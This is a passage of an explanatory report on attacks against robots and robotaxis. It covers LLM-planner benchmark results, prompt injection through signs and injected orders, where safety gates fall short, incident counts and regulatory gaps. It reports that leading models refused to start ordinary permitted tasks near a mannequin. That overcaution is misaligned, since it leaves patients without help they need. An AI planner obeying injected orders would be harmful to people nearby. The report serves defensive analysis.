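| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
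| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Each simulation figure comes from 276 runs, so the large reductions are probably real. The physical tests used a real robot arm with silicone knives and a mannequin. A planner that caused no harm in 13 physical runs could still have a true harm rate of up to 25% on such tasks.

The results do not show how much of the improvement came from the gates. Planners without LEASH also lacked the 13 rules, and the researchers did not test the rules alone. Jev's task gate stopped only about half of the unsafe requests in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. A written policy in the planner's instructions might therefore give a capable model much of the benefit.

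LEASH often prevented harm by leaving the task unfinished. In 63 simulated plan-repair runs with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, it cut harmful runs from 20 to 0 but raised successful ones only from 36 to 38. On the memory tasks, where GPT-6 Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, successes fell from 30 to 22 out of 45.

RoboRisk is a weak test of LEASH against attackers because nobody revised the injected texts to get past the gates. Without LEASH, the four planners tested in simulation obeyed an injected text in only one of 144 runs, so LEASH had little to prevent. Current models may have become better at rejecting such texts since the experiments with GPT-4o. But every injected order in RoboRisk was dangerous, such as putting a knife in someone's hand, so a model could refuse it as harmful without considering whether the text had any authority. The test therefore does not cover orders that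 seem harmless, such as a polite notice that sends a parcel to the wrong room.

LEASH added only 1.7% to the average run time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but those runs took about four minutes. One check takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, so LEASH suits a slow robot arm better than a vehicle in traffic.

The tests also showed that models may refuse to work near people. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra without LEASH safely completed 30 of 36 tasks that involved moving a sharp or heavy object around a hand or passing one to a person. On the real arm, none of the four leading models completed either of the two such tasks, with or without LEASH, and they mostly refused to start. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models began at once. Refusing is safe in a laboratory, but a care robot that stops working whenever someone is near is of little use to a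 patient.

### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest response to a detected attack is to switch off the motors. Colledanchise warned that this could be dangerous for a car on a motorway or a drone over a crowd.

If the car stops in its lane, it becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 94 metres to stop. The driver may not see the stationary car soon enough round a bend or in fog. It is usually safer for the car to slow down gradually and leave the traffic, but to do this it must locate the hard shoulder and detect whether another vehicle is in the way.

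A drone that cuts its motors 40 metres above a crowd takes almost three seconds to fall and lands at about 100 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is better, but it drains the battery and is impossible if the attack has disabled the gyroscope. The drone needs to reach clear ground while it still has power.

A fallback plan must therefore be ready before an attack and should not depend on anything the attacker has corrupted. A car whose camera may be compromised cannot use that camera alone to find the hard shoulder, which is one reason to have independent sensors. The robot must also start the plan early enough. The humanoid that Bao and colleagues attacked had already reached a posture from which its collision-avoidance software could not bring it safely through its next task.

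*AuthGuard-R* proposes authorising a few emergency actions in advance, so that the robot can take them without a signed mission. Under narrow conditions, it could stop, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. The robot could then still get out of the way if the gate that approves its movements failed. But an attacker who can create those conditions can trigger the emergency actions, so a false fire alarm might send every robot in a hospital to the same safe position.

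A more capable robot could make a new plan instead of using a prepared one. Colledanchise considered this important but wrote in 2021 that planning many steps ahead in an uncertain, changing environment was far beyond existing methods. Planners have improved since then, as the RoboRisk results show, but when a robot has just been misled, there is a particular reason not to rely on the same planner for recovery.

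### Human rescue and false calls

A robot needs a person's help when it cannot resolve a problem itself. *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that reducing human intervention can save money but that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe. Colledanchise suggested a rescue squad of people or other robots that would repair the robot on the spot or take it away for maintenance. The robot itself, a passer-by or another robot could call the squad.

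Allowing anyone to call makes it more likely that someone will report a robot that cannot call for itself, but it also makes hoaxes easy. Suppose a city has 1,000 delivery robots and each makes one unnecessary call every 50 days, for a total of 20 calls a day. If each visit takes half an hour, these calls take up ten of the 16 hours that two crews work in a day. An attacker who adds 15 hoax calls a day brings the total to 17.5 hours, so a robot blocking an ambulance may have to wait for a crew.

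A remote operator could look through the robot's camera before the company sends a crew. Checking all 35 calls would take 70 minutes at two minutes each, and the company would send a crew only when the robot needed one. But the attacker may have interfered with the camera and connection the operator relies on. Remote help can also make things worse, as it did for the Waymo passenger stuck beside traffic cones.

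The robot also has to check its rescuers, because the thieves who moved the boxes could arrive in reflective jackets and offer to take it for repair. A rescuer should need credentials that the robot or its operator can verify, just as a visiting robot should at a hospital door.

Colledanchise notes that all these remedies assume that somebody can undo what the robot has done. A crew can bring back a parcel from the wrong ward, but not undo a collision or take back medicine that a patient has swallowed. Before an action that cannot be undone, the robot has to ask for help, even if this causes more false calls. LEASH's commit gate is a limited version of this, since it pauses the robot only before pouring or letting go.

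### What these safeguards do not cover

RoboGuard, the signed mission and LEASH all depend on information about the robot's surroundings. If that information is false, each can follow its own rules and still approve a dangerous action. *AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a robot that is in Room 103 while its positioning system reports Room 101. The gate would approve an action that the nurse had authorised, but the robot would perform it in the wrong room.

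They also offer little protection from an authorised person who means harm. The nurse who teaches a painful lift could validly sign a mission to perform it. A safety check might stop the lift if it recognised the patient's pain, but the published tests did not include anything like this.

These safeguards would probably all fail against the moved boxes too, because the route breaks no rule unless somebody has marked the alley as dangerous. Checks on individual robots also would not prevent 50 genuine customers from filling a street with taxis.

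RoboGuard and the authorisation gate also cannot directly check robots run by vision-language-action models (VLAs), because both safeguards need a readable plan. Another program would first have to predict the outcome of the VLA's movements. LEASH can pause a VLA as it opens the gripper, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other hazards during a long movement go unchecked.

Liu and colleagues found the same emphasis on the last stages of the control loop in 61 defence studies, which mostly cover actions and monitoring while the robot runs. They found much less work on protecting a robot's memory, world state, internal network and the messages it receives from other robots.

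## How often do these attacks happen, and what do rules require?

Nobody seems to publish a dependable rate of attacks on autonomous robots. A company would want to know the rate for robots like its own when deciding whether to pay for a second sensor or a gate that checks its robot's plans. Most of the available numbers come from the companies that run the robots. These numbers cover vandalism or unfinished deliveries, so they are little help in estimating how often people deceive robots.

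### What delivery companies count

In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Ali Kashani, who runs the delivery company Serve Robotics, says trouble such as kicking, riding and graffiti occurs on less than 1% of 100,000 trips. That is fewer than 1,000 trips, but he gives no exact count. Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026) reports another of his figures, that 11 of 10,000 recent deliveries were incomplete. The 11 include robots that fell over and problems with infrastructure, so human interference explains only some of them.

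Both figures can be right if most robots that people interfere with still deliver the food. If people had interfered with 1% of those 10,000 deliveries, or 100, at most 11 of them would have failed as a result.

In *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, Jacobs reports Kashani's claim that 99.8% of scheduled deliveries are completed. That would mean 20 failures per 10,000 deliveries instead of 11. Chance alone could explain the difference (the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 11 is about 5 to 20), and the two figures may cover different months.

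Serve's competitors disclose less about interference. Starship's chief executive told Business Insider that nobody had stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries, and that interference was too rare for the company to track as a major metric. Coco Robotics has had no thefts either and calls vandalism "immaterial to the business". Thefts are easy to count because the robot is gone, but a company can't show that other interference is rare if it doesn't track it closely.

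Briefly's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, a short summary of another outlet's article, reports an older, higher figure of about 1,600 incidents of vandalism in Kiwibot's first 80,000 campus deliveries. It gives no date for the incidents, and a second-hand figure from one campus is weak evidence of how often robots are vandalised on city streets in 2026.

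| Company | What it counted | Number | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Trips with kicking, riding or graffiti | Under 1% | 100,000 trips | Semafor |
| Serve | Incomplete deliveries, any cause | 11 | 10,000 deliveries | Business Insider |
| Serve | Unfinished deliveries, any cause | 0.2% | Not given | Jacobs |
| Starship | Stolen robots | 0 | Over 9 million deliveries | Business Insider |
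| Kiwibot | Incidents of vandalism | About 1,600 (2%) | 80,000 deliveries | Briefly |

None of these rows would reliably include a behavioural attack. If thieves diverted a robot into an alley, swapped the medicine and let the robot continue, the delivery would count as complete. It would also count as complete if someone had hidden a recording device on the robot.

The companies also have a reason to play down attacks. Serve lost more than $100 million last year on revenue of $2.7 million, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), so it depends on its investors. Online videos, in contrast, make attacks seem more common than they are. Three men in Sacramento got nearly 2.5 million views for a video of themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement, but this was one incident among roughly 5,000 robots working across the United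 States.

### Robotaxis

Waymo publishes a lot about crashes but has given reporters no count of attacks. In The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), its spokesperson called one attack a "rare occurrence". The article also reports that the company made 15 million trips in 2025. One attack per million trips would mean 15 attacks that year, and one per 10,000 would mean 1,500. A company could fairly call either rate rare, but a city's police would treat them very differently.

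The risk of attack per trip depends on the number of trips as well as the number of attacks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines 75 self-driving-car incidents that the press reported between July 2014 and February 2025, and compares them with the collision reports that California requires. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat, while the rate per mile driven fell. Waymo tripled its trips in 2025, so even if attacks on its cars had doubled, the risk per trip would have fallen by a third.

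Average rates don't help a passenger whose car somebody has trapped, and they don't help much with forecasting either. The cone attacks in Denver show that one determined person can change a city's figures. Average rates are more useful for predicting random faults than for predicting attacks by people who can repeat a trick as soon as they find it works.

### Force and exploited behaviour

Attacks that would also work on a robot that was parked and switched off, such as kicking it, don't require anyone to deceive the robot or understand its rules. One example is the tyre slashing described in The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?*, for which Waymo sued a woman in 2024, alleging damage to 19 cars. Other examples are the attacks on delivery robots that The Business Times describes, including a crowd that pounded a robot in Los Angeles and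 a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge.

Blocking a robotaxi depends on the car's rules. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger open up. The car stayed still for around five minutes until they gave up. The passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, told a reporter that he felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

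Many attacks combine vandalism with manipulation of the robot's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which rests on a single newspaper report, describes two men who stopped a Waymo in San Francisco on 9 May 2026. One held the bumper, which reportedly kept the car from moving, while they smashed the windows with a passenger inside. Remote support declined the passenger's request to move the car. A tally of vandalism would include the broken windows but not the obstruction that gave the men time to break them.

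In January, Waymo's support staff had also told three passengers trapped by a protester in San Francisco that they would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby. The car got away only because bystanders' cheering distracted the man and drew him far enough from it. An attacker can therefore rely on the company's policy as well as the car's software to keep the car in place.

These cases show that people exploit robotaxis' caution, but a few news reports cannot show how often. Reporters are also more likely to hear about an attack with a frightened passenger than about an empty car stuck behind a cone for ten minutes.

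### Why the record is thin

American companies must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The order counts an event as a crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If a ring of cones traps a robotaxi for an hour and nothing hits it, the company has no crash to report. If another car then runs into it, the company may have to report the collision, but not the trapping.

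If somebody set up a crash, the written narrative is the natural place in the report to explain it. But the narrative is one of only three parts that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the automation version and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Anyone counting attacks from the published data would therefore have to start with narratives that are sometimes missing. In its guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), NHTSA also warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several may describe the same crash, and that it has not normalised the totals.

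This system probably doesn't cover delivery robots, because the order applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads and most of these robots use pavements. NHTSA can look into incidents without a crash and can act on press reports, but only if it hears about the incidents.

The police often don't hear about these attacks. Serve told Semafor that it calls the police or tries to identify the attacker only when the situation is dangerous. A Philadelphia police spokesperson told The Business Times that the department knows only about the attacks people report. Companies do sometimes report persistent trouble. Waymo, for example, called the police at least six times over standoffs in Santa Monica, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

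The remaining source is the companies' own recordings. Robotaxis have cameras facing in every direction, and several delivery companies employ people who watch their robots remotely. Operators could probably count blocked robots fairly well, but they have little reason to publish the result.

Even the operator may not recognise a successful deception, because robots often stop for ordinary reasons. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists robotaxis that repeatedly stopped in San Francisco traffic lanes and blocked buses and trams, others that stopped in bad places because of the weather, and around ten that stopped together in North Beach in 2023. If somebody had caused one of these stops with a false sensor signal, it would have looked much the same to bystanders. An engineer who found no fault afterwards might just record an unexplained stop.

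The record is therefore biased towards attacks that leave visible damage, such as a broken window. An attack that gradually falsifies a robot's position may leave only a log entry that looks like bad reception.

### Sensor spoofing outside the laboratory

There appear to be few, if any, publicly documented cases of someone spoofing the sensors of a civilian delivery robot or robotaxi outside a test. The attacks described earlier on LiDARs, drone gyroscopes and the yacht's GPS were all researchers' experiments.

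Satellite positioning is the most likely exception. Armed forces broadcast false GPS signals around conflict zones, and these have given nearby civilian ships and airliners wrong positions. A civilian drone in the same area could be misled too, even if nobody had targeted it. In a better-known civilian incident, 46 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour in October 2018. The organisers blamed GPS jamming, which drowns out the real signal instead of imitating it.

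The lack of cases is weak evidence that spoofing is rare, since victims may mistake it for a fault. Spoofing is probably still uncommon, though, because a person who wants to stop a robotaxi can stand in front of it without any equipment. Spoofing would make more sense for attackers who wanted to stay out of sight or steer the robot somewhere, and they would also be the hardest to notice.

### What the rules would cover

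Regulators have mostly written rules for machine failures and computer break-ins. Four attacks show the gaps in these rules: a corrupted file in the robot's software, a false LiDAR signal, a ring of cones, and a sign that the robot treats as an order. The answers below are interpretations, because courts and regulators have not yet tested the rules on attacks like these.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Most delivery, hospital and factory robots would count as machinery, but ordinary road vehicles have their own approval system. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, which plainly covers the corrupted file. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that software.

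A false laser pulse fits that section poorly because it changes no file. Section 1.2.1 is more useful because it requires control systems, where the risks call for it, to withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. LiDAR attacks have been published for years, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable.

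The word "hazardous" limits the regulation to safety, so it offers little protection against attacks that make a robot do the wrong thing without creating a hazard. A sign that sends a hospital robot into a visitor creates a hazard, but one that sends a parcel to the wrong ward may not. Cones around a delivery robot on a wide pavement create no hazard.

The same section also requires certain autonomous machines to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, and national authorities can request this data. The records could help an investigator work out why a robot steered into the road, but they won't show the public how often attacks happen.

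The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) applies in full from 11 December 2027 to most connected products sold in the EU, though not to vehicles approved under the EU's road-safety rules. It requires manufacturers to protect data, commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, so it covers the corrupted file. Whether it covers the false LiDAR signal is arguable. The signal makes the robot record wrong data and doesn't alter data already recorded, but the act also requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces. A sign that overrides the nurse's order could count as exploiting a vulnerability in the planner. The rule exploited with cones is hard to call a vulnerability because the manufacturer chose it on purpose.

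One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. This could improve the record of attacks if manufacturers report spoofing and malicious signs, but they may decide that neither exploits a vulnerability.

ISO 10218:2025 is a two-part international standard for industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. The new edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only for cases where poor security could affect safety. These requirements would cover a corrupted safety setting. The standard does not apply to delivery robots. In a factory, designers normally want a robot to stop at an unexpected obstacle.

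Guidance on threats to factory robots can also leave out false physical signals. Karachristou and Clark, in *1.4 Impact of security on safety*, apply the STRIDE checklist to a welding robot that works beside people. They list sensor spoofing, but their examples are replacing the sensor or imitating its digital identity, and a laser pulse does neither. They do include an attacker who triggers the robot's safety features to stop it working, which is close to what the cones do.

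ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken, for example because a camera cannot cope with low sun. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a vehicle's functions. An engineer following the standard would study confusing roadworks, misread signs and stray light from another car's LiDAR. The same conditions would probably fall outside the standard if an attacker created them on purpose.

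Other rules cover deliberate attacks on cars. Hong notes that UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers in many markets to maintain certified cybersecurity management throughout a vehicle's life, and that ISO/SAE 21434 sets engineering standards for the same purpose. The regulation lists using a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor as an example of a threat, so a false LiDAR pulse should count as one too. The United States does not apply the regulation.

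| Rule | Corrupted file | False LiDAR signal | Ring of cones | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if safety-critical | Probably, if it creates a hazard | Only if stopping is hazardous | Only if it creates a hazard |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Yes, if it affects safety | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| ISO 21448 | No | Accidental interference only | Genuine roadworks only | Honest mistakes only |
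| UN Regulation 155 | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |

The cone attack has the best field evidence, but rules cover it least because nobody has corrupted anything and the car has stopped safely. The 50 Waymo orders are poorly covered for the same reason. They happened even though California, according to Hong, requires companies to show that they can safely monitor, update and maintain their fleets.

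Extending cybersecurity law to cover traffic cones would probably be a mistake, since somebody would have to prove what the person who placed them intended. A regulator could instead limit how long a robotaxi may block a road or hold a passenger, whatever the cause, including pranks, roadworks and software faults. Companies would have to report each time they exceeded the limit, and these reports would provide the count of trapped cars that is missing now. The limit would need an exception for cars that cannot move without endangering someone, because a company might otherwise meet it by letting its cars drive at people in their way.
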